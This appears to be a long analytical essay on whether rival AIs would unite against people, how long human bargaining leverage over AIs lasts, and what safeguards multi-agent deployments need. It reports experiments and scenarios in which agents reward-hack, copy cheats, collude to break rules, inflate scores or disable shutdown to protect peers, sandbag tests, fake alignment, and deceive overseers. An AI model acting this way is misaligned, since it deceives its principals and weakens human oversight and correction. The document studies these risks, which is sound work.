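Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. If one AI in ten shared our goals, a single AI in charge would have a 10% chance of sharing them. With many AIs, a tenth would be on our side, and people might also matter as coalition partners, as small states sometimes do. But that tenth would help much less if the other nine-tenths united.

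The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an early argument that they might, in *trade or merge?* (2008). Two firms that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with not knowing what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these costs, but the larger firm has more trouble getting its managers and staff to serve its owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs better, because they could create a third AI that pursued a combination of their goals:

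combined goal = *w* × A's goal + (1 − *w*) × B's goal

The weight *w* would depend on how strong each AI was. To see why they might agree, suppose A and B could fight over resources worth 100, and fighting would destroy 20. If both know that A has a 60% chance of winning, A can expect 48 from a war and B can expect 32. Any division that gives A between 48 and 68 is better for both than war. If each thinks its own chance of winning is 70%, each expects 56 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

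People often fail to make such deals because they disagree about who would win or can't trust the other side to keep its word. AIs might do better on both counts if they could inspect each other's workings and jointly build a successor to replace them. Current AIs can't do this. Because the ability to cooperate is a matter of degree, it would probably improve in steps that people had some chance to notice.

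One of the two conclusions in Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, is a reply to Hanson's view that people should care more about sharing laws with machines than about sharing values. Hanson compares us to retirees choosing a country, who mainly need the locals to respect property. If the machines rely on the laws that protect our property to keep the peace among themselves, they have a reason to preserve those laws. But AIs that keep the peace by merging don't need laws for that, so our property would lose this protection.

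The other conclusion is that an AI people can switch off or change would have difficulty merging with one they can't, because people could still alter part of the result. If merging is a big advantage, the AIs that people control best may be left out. Developers would then have to choose between keeping control of an AI and letting it compete.

The history of colonialism suggests that rivalry among the strong need not protect the weak. European powers fought one another for centuries, yet they still divided up much of Africa and took land elsewhere. The treaties and balance of power between them did not protect the people who lived there. However, European states did not depend on the people they colonised to keep running, whereas AIs still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. The analogy therefore fits a future in which AIs no longer need people better than it fits the present.

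### Two fictional pacts

*AI 2027* describes how an agreement between rival AIs might look from outside like a treaty between their countries. In its scenario, the leading American and Chinese AIs have different goals, neither of which their makers intended, but they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, so both countries hurry to put AI in charge of their militaries. In 2029 the countries make peace, which people celebrate, and agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve everyone, but it serves the two AIs that designed it and runs both countries as a singleton.

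The 2026 scenario has more rivals, and the defeat is less complete. An American AI called Agent-4, which has its own aims, lets Chinese hackers steal it and then joins forces with the Chinese AI. A third AI, Elara-3, is loyal to its American owners. When the government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, Elara-3 correctly reports that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and accuses Elara-3 in return, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down, but copies have already escaped. In the end, all three AIs make a deal that leaves Elara-3 and the people it serves with Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

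Elara-3's side is stronger and would probably have won a war. It accepts a quarter because, like the people it represents, it wants to avoid deaths and would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. Its loyalty to people weakens its position when it bargains with AIs that don't care who dies.

Both stories depend on the AIs finding a way to trust each other. According to the commentary on the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI at first stay together because neither could seize power alone. The later deal needs inspections, the closure of most data centres, and finally a new AI to enforce it. The author tried other endings and was surprised to arrive at one so similar to an ending of *AI 2027*, but admits borrowing Consensus-1 from it. The two scenarios therefore shouldn't count as independent support for the idea that rival AIs would unite.

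### Reasons for AIs to fight or inform on one another

AIs with different goals also threaten each other. Suppose two of them plan to take over together, and each has a 50% chance of ending up in control if both wait until they are ready. If one betrays the other early, it has a 60% chance and its partner has 10%. If both betray each other early, each has 20%. Each does better by betraying the other early, whatever the other does, so the alliance fails. A merger would solve this, but each AI would have to trust the other until the merger was complete.

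Some AIs may not have time to form an alliance, because developers keep releasing new models. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of overpowering people today, and that chance doubles every year. To take over, it would also have to beat every other AI with the same ambition. If the number of those AIs triples every year, its overall chance falls by a third each year. It would do best to try at once, although it would almost certainly fail. People would then see a series of failed attempts and have time to respond. This reasoning applies only to AIs that want to take over and decide purely by their odds of success, and it may not apply to any real system.

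People can also reward AIs that expose a plot. If a successful plot would give each of two AIs half of everything, and it has a 10% chance of success, taking part is worth 5% of everything on average. A guaranteed reward worth more than that makes informing the better choice. If the plot has a 90% chance, the reward has to exceed 45%. Rewards are therefore much cheaper early on, while people are still likely to win. (They also require AIs to believe that people will keep their promises, which is part of the wider question of how people and AIs bargain.)

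Large plots should be harder to keep secret than small ones, but mainly when the AIs involved behave differently from one another. If each AI in a plot has an independent 5% chance of informing, the chance that none does is 60% with ten AIs and 8% with fifty. If the fifty are copies that all make the same decision, the chance that none informs is 95%.

Having AIs inform on each other also does little good if people can't tell which one is right, as with Elara-3 and Agent-4. Foresight Institute makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on informers. It argues that an AI that is a small player among many gains from rules that let it trade with all the others, so it has a reason to resist anyone who would overturn them. That is a good reason to keep any one AI from becoming too large. This incentive protects people less well, because the AIs could preserve rules that protect only each other.

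### Whether agents side with one another in experiments

Experiments with current models show how readily agents copy each other's bad behaviour, though they don't show AIs planning to share power. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that correct code would always fail. It was told not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task as specified. In many experiments, agents could see their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it.

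These results all come from copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents copied a cheat much more often when the system had accepted it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it hadn't.

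Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it was 12% by then. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the cheating stopped when these networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

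The effect also varied by model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this resistance doesn't extend to all Claude models.

These experiments are more relevant to whether AIs can hold one another to rules than to whether they would form alliances. An agent that sees others break a rule and get away with it may join in instead of reporting them. But copying a teammate's cheat is very different from forming an alliance, because the agents in these experiments didn't need each other's help, weren't working for rival principals, and gained no power over anyone.

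Some agents do report others for cheating. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent discovered how to fool the program that checked the proofs, and the trick spread through a shared library. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly by then, and they used the trick to get the other 34 past the checker in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents resisted by checking suspicious proofs, warning others and filing complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement. Even copies of one model therefore took different sides, which casts some doubt on the idea that a firm made of copies would have no internal conflicts.

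A shared reward can lead agents to break their instructions together. A Polish newspaper report, Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, describes an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of agents judged each other's work and shared a bonus for correct verdicts. The rules allowed an agent to approve work only after seeing the complete log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn, so an obedient agent had to reject everything. In 94% of task sequences, the pair broke the rule together. Most of the work they approved was correct, so they were evading an awkward rule more than hiding failures. Rival agents usually have opposed rewards, but they might also both gain by ignoring a rule.

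### Whether models protect other models

AIs that tend to protect one another might refuse to help people shut a rival down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested eight models on tasks that could lead to another agent's shutdown. One task was to grade the other agent's work, given information that a low score would get that agent shut down. Another was to move recent files off a server that was about to close, when the other agent's files were too old to qualify. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being asked, by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown process or copying the files to safety. They did this most for agents that had previously cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%, but also for some that hadn't.

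A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same pattern in most scenarios with five of the models, though the rates for one model differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as often as they protected the AI. They seem to be lenient towards colleagues of any kind, so the pattern is poor evidence of solidarity among AIs. This leniency is still a problem for anyone who relies on one AI to judge another, though it should be a smaller problem between rival AIs, which have less history of working well together.

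### What copies of one model say about rivals

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that in 2026, agents OpenAI was testing worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests and attacked another company's systems in the process. This might be weak evidence about whether rival AIs would cooperate, because one company's agents have similar training and don't represent opposing groups. Copies of a single model are even more alike, and in some ways resemble one agent doing many things at once.

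There are two reasons to take this evidence seriously. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, suggests that training agents to work in teams may teach them to go along with other agents in general. If so, the habit could extend to a rival's agent that behaves like a colleague. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes a test consistent with this, in which agents were more likely to reveal a secret when a group of unfamiliar agents pressed them for it. This is closer to manipulation than to an alliance, but both harm the people the agent represents.

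The other reason is that rivals often buy from the same supplier. Two firms on opposite sides of a deal may both use copies of one model, so findings about copies apply to them fairly directly. Different instructions may be enough to keep each agent working for its own firm on ordinary business, but may not be if the model has an aim of its own that both copies share. In that case, a market with three suppliers could contain three potential coalitions, however many firms compete there.

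None of these experiments tested whether agents from different companies, working for opposed principals, would unite against both principals. The pricing experiments come closest, since some pairs of models from different companies did stop competing, but their owners profited and only the customers lost. A direct test would need a deal that benefits the agents and harms both principals, and a way for each agent to report the other. That is hard to design because researchers don't know what, if anything, current models want for themselves.

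## Estimating how long people keep bargaining power over AIs

Even if rival AIs stayed separate and evenly matched, people could end up with very little. Today AIs need people to make their chips, run their power stations and repair their buildings, and people can still switch most of them off. Each of these facts gives an AI, or its owner, a reason to accept people's terms. If both stopped being true, those reasons would disappear, however many AIs there were.

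### Why a fair bargain can leave people worse off

People's leverage over AIs is their ability to withhold things from the AIs or make the AIs worse off. This leverage affects the disagreement point, which is what each side is left with if bargaining fails.

A disagreement point can be worse than what someone had before the bargaining began. Suppose a shopkeeper earns £1,000 a week until a supermarket opens next door and offers to sell the shop's bread. If they can't agree, the shopkeeper will lose customers and earn only £600. A deal that brings in £700 is therefore worth accepting, even though the shopkeeper would have been better off if the supermarket had never opened.

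Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this reasoning to people and AI. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, which may be worse than the life they had before AI. So the relationship may not stay good for people even if they and AIs go on needing each other, which some writers hope will be enough. Mohseni asks how long people can stay at least as well off as they were before AI, and what that depends on.

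### What an AI that doesn't care about people would give them

Mohseni's model treats people as one party and AIs as another, so alignment here means how far the AI's goals match those of people in general. The two sides divide a fixed amount of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. Human well-being is

1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1. If AI raises *s* to 4, people need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, because each unit does the work of four.

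The AI also has a goal of its own. Its capability, κ, is how much it achieves per unit of resources with human support. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of this that it could achieve without people. The AI's output is therefore

κ × (1 − *x*) with human support, or θ × κ × (1 − *x*) without it

People can support the AI only if their share is large enough to sustain their work and institutions.

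Suppose κ is 10, θ is 0.5 and the AI doesn't care about people at all. If it took everything and worked alone, it would achieve 5. If it gave people 30% and kept their support, it would achieve 7, so it does better by paying them. It would accept any human share up to 50%. In general, such an AI will give up at most 1 − θ:

| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share it would give people | Enough if people need 25%? |
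|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 25% | Only just matches life before AI |
| 0.9 | 10% | No |
| 1 | Nothing | No |

If sustaining human work takes no more than a quarter of the resources, exchange alone can leave both sides better off only while θ is below 0.75. This limit doesn't depend on the AI's capability, κ. At θ = 0.8, an AI with κ = 10 does better alone, achieving 8 instead of the 7.5 it would achieve if it gave people a quarter of the resources. An AI with κ = 100 also does better alone, achieving 80 instead of 75.

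People may not get a good deal even when the limit shows that one is possible. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer only enough to keep people working and stop them from rejecting the deal. Suppose people need 5% of the resources to keep working, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave them half as well off as before AI. The AI could then offer them about 9.5%, which would also leave them half as well off as before AI. They would have to accept this even if the AI couldn't function without them.

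Mohseni also considers one possible path on which the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. On this path, people need a third of the resources, so a good deal remains possible until θ reaches 0.67. But they actually fall below their old position earlier, when θ is about 0.34.

### When AIs no longer need people

At θ = 1, an AI that doesn't care about people loses something on every unit of resources it leaves them, but it might still leave them a share if they could hurt it. In Mohseni's model, the fraction of the AI's potential output that people can destroy must exceed the fraction of resources they need. Potential output, κ, is what the AI could produce with all the resources. If people need a quarter of the resources and can destroy 3 units of output, they are safe when κ is 10, because they can destroy 30% of it. When κ is 100, they can destroy only 3%, and the AI does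 better by accepting that loss than by giving up a quarter of the resources.

Without leverage, people depend on the AI's alignment, α, which is the weight it gives to their well-being. The AI gives the remaining weight, 1 − α, to its own goal. Giving people a quarter of the resources costs an AI with κ = 10 2.5 units of output and raises human well-being from 0 to 0.632, its level before AI. For the AI to prefer this to leaving them nothing, we need

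α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × 2.5

so α must be at least 0.80. With κ = 100, the cost is 25 and α must be at least 0.975. These are minimums for any way of bargaining. If the AI has all the bargaining power, α must be about 0.87 and 0.985 instead.

The value of α depends on how we measure well-being, so an α of 0.80 doesn't mean that an AI is 80% aligned in any everyday sense. If we measured well-being in units a tenth as large, 0.80 would become 0.28 without any change in the AI's behaviour. But on any fixed scale, the required alignment approaches 1 if the value of extra resources to the AI keeps growing relative to their value to people. Mohseni describes such an AI as having insatiable goals.

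### Why competition between AIs doesn't solve this

If several AIs need human work, they will bid for it. If θ is 0.6, an AI that wins people's support by offering them a share *x* achieves κ × (1 − *x*), and one that loses achieves 0.6κ. Each is therefore willing to bid up to 40%, well above the quarter people need. This rivalry gives people a strong bargaining position while AIs depend on them.

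At θ = 0.9, however, the bidding stops at 10%, and at θ = 1 there is no bidding. Competition can get people the full value of what they supply, but it doesn't increase the need for it. The bidders may also bargain as a single party because they are copies of one model or belong to one developer.

Competition among people reduces their bargaining power. Suppose two countries both have workers who can maintain data centres, and an AI needs workers from only one country. Each country can undercut the other until the winner gets no more than it would have without a deal. This happens however badly the AI needs the work, so groups that supply the same thing lose their leverage first. A group keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the only factory for a particular chip, or if rival suppliers agree not to undercut one another.

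In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of people controls a scarce input that the AI needs. The elite stays above its old position without any alignment until θ is about 0.92, while everyone else needs an alignment (α) of 0.81 to stay above theirs when θ is only 0.5. But control of the input doesn't explain this gap by itself, because the example also assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. If they matched the elite on both, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

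The same reasoning applies if AIs have no goals of their own and only serve their owners. The owners are then the other party, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. Most people can lose out without any AI disobeying anyone, as with gradual disempowerment and the concentration of AI among a few owners.

### Whether people would act before losing their leverage

People could try to stop AI development while they still have leverage. Both sides might prefer an agreement in which development continues and the AI promises to keep treating people well. But once the AI is stronger, it may have no reason to keep the promise. If people expect this, they do better by stopping development, even though both sides then lose its benefits.

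Mohseni works through an example in which an AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 and people can stop the change beforehand. They stop it, leaving both sides worse off, in 65% of the cases considered if the AI has no alignment and in 86% if its degree of alignment, α, is 0.8. Moderate alignment makes these stops more common because people start out better off and so have more to lose. The stops disappear only when α passes about 0.995. The AI could also prevent them by committing irreversibly to future terms.

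People would also need to know when to stop an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI that wants to continue does better by performing badly on tests, as long as hiding its ability has few drawbacks and usually works. This is true whether or not the AI is aligned, so catching it hiding its ability would not show that letting it continue was dangerous unless people already had other reasons to think so. In other models, AIs might reveal themselves through early failed attempts to take power, but an AI that can wait has little reason to try early.

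### Whether aligned AIs survive competition

The analysis so far has assumed that the AI's alignment stays the same. In practice, developers keep making new versions, and users copy the ones that do well. Mohseni considers what happens if versions spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned versions leave some resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything unless someone catches and penalises them.

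Misaligned variants spread when

chance of detection × share of resources lost if caught < share that aligned variants give up

Suppose aligned variants leave people a quarter of their resources and misaligned variants leave them nothing. If monitors catch 40% of misaligned variants and take half their resources, misaligned variants keep 80% on average while aligned ones keep 75%, so the misaligned ones spread. If they start with 1% of all AI resources and both kinds grow in proportion to what they keep, they will have half after about 70 rounds. If monitors catch 60% instead, misaligned variants keep only 70% on average and die out.

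Regulators can impose the penalty, but so can developers who retire a bad model and customers who stop using it. But if AIs do the monitoring, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. With a 60% detection rate at the start, misaligned variants die out if they hold less than about 17% of AI resources and take over if they hold more.

One well-aligned AI can't easily make up for the others. Even if every AI cares somewhat about people, each may prefer to leave supporting people to another AI, because people benefit equally whichever AI provides the support, and the AIs that give the least then grow fastest.

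This argument is weaker if customers choose AIs for being trustworthy, because an aligned AI could then gain more business than it gives up. In the model, lost customers are a penalty on misaligned variants, but that penalty depends on customers being able to tell them from aligned ones. In Anthropic's staff market, people mostly failed to notice when they had a worse agent.

### Restoring the AIs that help people

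Alignment can also persist because people reward it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study AIs that sometimes need people to repair them. They group AIs into lineages, meaning copies that share a design and a tendency to help people. A copy that helps people gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to make more copies. Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in the shared design or a power failure, hits the whole lineage. Helping people slightly slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but if people restore the helpful copies first, a lineage that never helps may not survive a shock.

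When people offer no reward except restoration, natural selection favours helping this share of the time:

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a* + *h*) ÷ (2*a* − 1)

The share is 0 if the result is negative and 1 if the result is above 1. The chance of a shock in each round of training and deployment is *p*. People's accuracy, *a*, is the chance they restore a helpful copy, and 1 − *a* is the chance they restore an unhelpful one. The ratio *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it.

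Suppose *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%. If people never make mistakes and the AIs can't restore themselves, selection favours helping 20% of the time. Alignment then disappears if either of two thresholds is crossed:

- **People's accuracy.** It must be above about 86%, even if the AIs can't restore themselves at all.
- **The AIs' ability to restore themselves.** It must be below about 20% of people's ability, even if people are perfectly accurate. If their accuracy is 95%, the limit falls to about 13%.

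Both thresholds can be crossed over time. AIs can invest in repairing themselves. Once a unit of resources brings an AI more recovery through self-repair than through helping people, selection favors self-repair and helpfulness drops to zero. AIs can also become less dependent on people without any new technology. Suppose each AI's ability to restore itself is 4% of what people can offer it. If the number of AIs grows tenfold and people's total capacity stays the same, each AI gets a tenth of the help, and its ability to restore itself rises to 40% of what people can offer.

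People can get worse at telling which AIs are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the result whether or not they checked. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people, in which those who don't check have more descendants. That would take generations, whereas AI designs change in months. But companies and customers could stop paying for checks much sooner, for the same reason. Checking can sustain itself once enough people do it, if those who check get enough of the benefit themselves.

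The alignment that survives may also be too little. Suppose each helpful act does people twice as much good as each self-directed act does harm. Once AIs affect people's lives far more than anything else does, at least a third of their acts must be helpful for people to avoid decline, but selection in the earlier example favours only 20%.

Dependence can still protect people in that case. Lo and Zhao prove that, in their model, the human population can't shrink to zero if AIs have no way to restore themselves. As the population shrinks, people become less able to restore AIs, and each shock then destroys more of the AIs that were harming them.

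Lo and Zhao also qualify Mohseni's result about penalties by showing that a larger penalty isn't always better. In one example, aligned behaviour reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to be aligned reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. A penalty that cuts the growth of AIs judged misaligned by less than about 12% is too weak to make alignment worthwhile. A penalty above about 56% favours pretending, because evaluators sometimes penalise aligned AIs by mistake but never penalise successful pretenders. If pretending reduced growth no more than aligned behaviour did, no penalty would favour alignment.

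Alignment achieved through such penalties may not last after the penalties end. Suppose alignment reduces growth by 5% in each normal round and people restore AIs regardless of how they behave. After 50 rounds, which could take one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed AIs would have fallen to about 8% of its earlier value.

### Comparative advantage

The best-known reply to worries about people becoming unnecessary is that AIs could be better than people at everything and still gain by hiring them. The economics writer Noah Smith argues this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). Suppose an AI can use a certain amount of computing power to do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering, while a human doctor can do $200 worth of medical work in the same time. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up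 $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medical work. It is better for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, even though the AI is five times as good a doctor. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that they give up less than the AI does to provide it.

This argument requires only that the amount of AI be limited by something people don't need, such as computer chips, however capable AI becomes. Smith accepts that it fails if the limit is something people also need. Suppose a person's food, heating and housing use energy that could run an AI earning $500 a day, while the person's work is worth $200 a day. The AI's owner can then outbid the person for the energy. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners got rid of most of them when motor vehicles made better use of the land and labour that horses required.

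Smith thinks chips are more likely than energy to be the limiting resource, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. This is reasonable evidence about the recent past, but the trend might change if AIs could design and build better factories. Smith also favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use, which would make the protection people get from comparative advantage depend partly on government policy.

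Even if chips remain scarce, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a good wage. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that we can't infer from it how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will gain. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage implies that θ is below 1, but people can support themselves only if 1 − θ is larger than the share they need to live on. If human work adds 10% to what AIs can produce and people need 25%, they can't earn enough despite their comparative advantage.

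A possible gain from trade may not lead to trade. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models two traders who can each spend money on their own production or on the other's. Neither buys from the other in any equilibrium unless buying at least doubles what each gets for an extra dollar, because money spent on the other trader comes back only if that trader spends it in return. The model fixes the total amount of money and what each dollar buys, so trade in real markets may occur with smaller gains. By the same reasoning, people might do better in the long run by trading among themselves than by buying from a far more capable AI.

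### Cheap people and contented AIs

Economic growth could greatly reduce the share of resources needed to support people. Suppose AI becomes ten times as capable, with κ rising from 10 to 100, and resources in human hands also become ten times as productive. People then need one-fortieth of the resources instead of a quarter, and the minimum alignment at θ = 1 stays at 0.80 instead of rising to 0.975. This is a good reply to the claim that people will need almost perfectly aligned AI. But an AI that doesn't care about people at all would still gain by taking the last fortieth. There are also limits to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs.

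An AI might have goals it can fully satisfy. For example, an AI that wants to run one laboratory well may have no use for more territory. Mohseni solved the model for thousands of combinations of settings, with goals whose value grew with capability and with goals whose value didn't. When AIs had high independence and bargaining power and people had a lot to lose, the typical alignment required was 0.98 for the first kind of goal and 0.51 for the second. These figures depend on the ranges of settings chosen, but they show how much the conclusion relies on the assumption that AIs always want more.

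An AI that neither needs people nor wants anything they have might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then be no worse off than before AI, although they would gain nothing from it. This holds only if AIs neither attack people nor compete with them for land and energy.

People may want to be able to correct AIs as well as live comfortably alongside them. Even an AI with a modest goal has a reason to resist correction that would stop it from reaching that goal. In one version of the model, control counts for 30% of people's well-being. If corrections succeed 30% of the time, an AI that expects to achieve its goal fully needs an α of at least 0.5 to accept them. If they succeed 90% of the time, it needs at least 0.75. An AI must therefore be more aligned to accept more effective oversight, but its capability doesn't affect these thresholds.

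AIs with satisfiable goals may have trouble surviving competition. An AI that stops acquiring resources when it has enough leaves the rest for others, so by Mohseni's selection result it would be outcompeted by AIs that never stop, unless someone penalised the ones that never stop. Satisfiable goals protect people much better where developers choose which AIs to copy than where AIs spread by keeping more resources.

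### Shared law and rights for AIs

Hanson hopes that shared laws will protect people. Unlike comparative advantage, such laws could protect property owners even if they weren't useful. If AIs respected property, people who owned a quarter of the resources could keep their old standard of living even at θ = 1.

AIs would need a reason not to steal from people. One possible reason is that an AI that did so would lose the trust and business of other AIs. If it lost 30% of its output as a result, stealing a quarter of the resources wouldn't be worthwhile. This loss could grow as AIs became more productive, unlike the fixed damage in the earlier example. Mohseni's assumption that the threat shrinks may therefore be wrong when the threat comes from other AIs.

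But those other AIs would have to treat stealing from people as seriously as stealing from one another. Mohseni adds that once people have lost their leverage, an AI that cares about them must enforce the law for them, or the law must be a constraint inside the AIs. Either way, people would again depend on alignment. Shared law would also do little for people who owned almost nothing to begin with. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that trading with AIs that have different values would in any case be far worse than having AIs that want people to do well.

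*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes changing the law so that AIs have more to gain from peace. Under current law, AIs are property, so a company can delete an AI and break any promise made to it. A capable AI with different goals therefore has little reason to cooperate. In the paper's example, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

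Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could then enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. If each small deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals give each side more than the 5,000 it would get from a single attack, and staying at peace could allow more deals after that.

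This calculation gives distant deals the same weight as immediate ones. Impatience can mean that no number of deals is enough, though Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean more deals were needed. If each side values the next deal at 99.9% of the present one, an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000. For peace to be worth more than 5,000, each side must value the next deal at more than 99.94% of the present one. A small chance that each deal will be the last has the same effect as impatience. Trade also doesn't remove the other equilibrium, in which both sides attack because each expects the other to. An AI that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading.

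Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less conflict today between Hindus and Muslims where the two groups had historically traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases was about to stop needing the other.

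Salib and Goldstein agree that rights provide no safety once people have nothing to offer AIs. They argue that people could have something to offer for a long time if chips limit AI more than energy does. If energy is the limit, they expect AIs to take over power production and "let humans starve in the dark". Rights therefore look most useful while AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but still need people. Rights could also shorten that period, because an AI that owns property can save up for the robots and power stations that would make it independent. An AI that makes contracts for itself also no longer acts only for its owner, who therefore gives up some control from the start.

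### The assumptions that decide how long leverage lasts

Both models show what follows if AIs become more independent, but not whether or when they will. Different conclusions depend on different assumptions:

| Assumption | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|
| AIs keep needing people less | Exchange could protect people indefinitely, for example if new tasks for people kept appearing |
| The damage people can do shrinks compared with what AIs produce | People could keep their share by threatening to impose costs |
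| AIs want resources that people have | Trade might end, but people would be no worse off than before AI |
| AIs' goals are insatiable | Moderate alignment could be enough |
| AIs that keep more resources spread faster | Alignment could last without constant penalties or rewards |

The first assumption matters most for timing. Mohseni doesn't estimate θ for current AIs, so any date is a guess. Suppose people now contribute 90% of what AIs can achieve, so θ is 0.1, and they need a quarter of the resources. Exchange stops protecting them once their contribution has halved about 1.85 times. That takes about nine years if it halves every five years, and about 37 if it halves every twenty.

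Doubling the productivity of resources in human hands would halve the share people need, so their share could halve only one extra time before it was too small. Strong AI bargaining power can cancel this gain. On Mohseni's path, people fell below their old position about one halving before their share reached the limit.

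## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

In 2026 people still decide how much authority an AI agent gets, and they can usually take it back. They can therefore put safeguards in place, but nobody can apply all of them alone. A fund can cap its own agent's spending but can't find out whether a thousand other funds have set the same cap. It also has little reason to stop its agent from colluding if that is profitable.

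The framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government sorts controls by who can apply them. Where agents from several organisations meet under shared rules, each organisation controls its own agent. An agreement sets out what the organisations owe one another. Shared infrastructure can check identities, keep joint records or pause trading. Governments can do what none of these can, such as make a firm pay for harm to outsiders.

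### What a principal can do alone

A limit on spending or trading protects against failure whether the agent misreads its instructions, is tricked or has aims of its own. The software that carries out the agent's actions has to enforce the limit, since a model can ignore one written in its instructions. In Liu's negotiation tests, this kind of enforcement stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements.

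A limit can fail because it applies to each order but not to the total. If a fund caps each order at £1 million, an agent can still buy £5 million of shares through ten orders of £500,000. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, tells firms to check the total as well as each part. A limit can also be out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only when negotiations began, days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again just before each commitment would prevent this. Even a limit that works blocks some good trades and doesn't stop bad ones below it.

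Human approval can catch some of those bad trades, but it is slow. If an agent places 2,000 orders a day and a person needs three minutes to judge each one, reviewing them all would take 100 hours, while reviewing the largest 1% would take one hour. Approval is most useful for acts that the principal can't undo alone, such as sending confidential data to another firm. The case for approval is based more on reasoning than on measurement. It fails if reviewers approve out of habit or see only the agent's own account of the trade.

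Without logs, an owner may never find out what went wrong, though logs don't prevent anything. An owner's log covers only one side of a deal, so Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign its records and add them to a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. A signature proves that a firm stood by a record, but the record may still be false. Logs of an agent's reasoning can reveal plans to collude, but a developer who trains the agent to keep such plans out of its logs may only teach it to hide the plans.

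The ability to change supplier protects an owner whose supplier raises prices, changes its model or fails. The owner has to keep paying for a second system that is ready to use and for staff who can run it. The protection does not work if both suppliers use the same underlying model.

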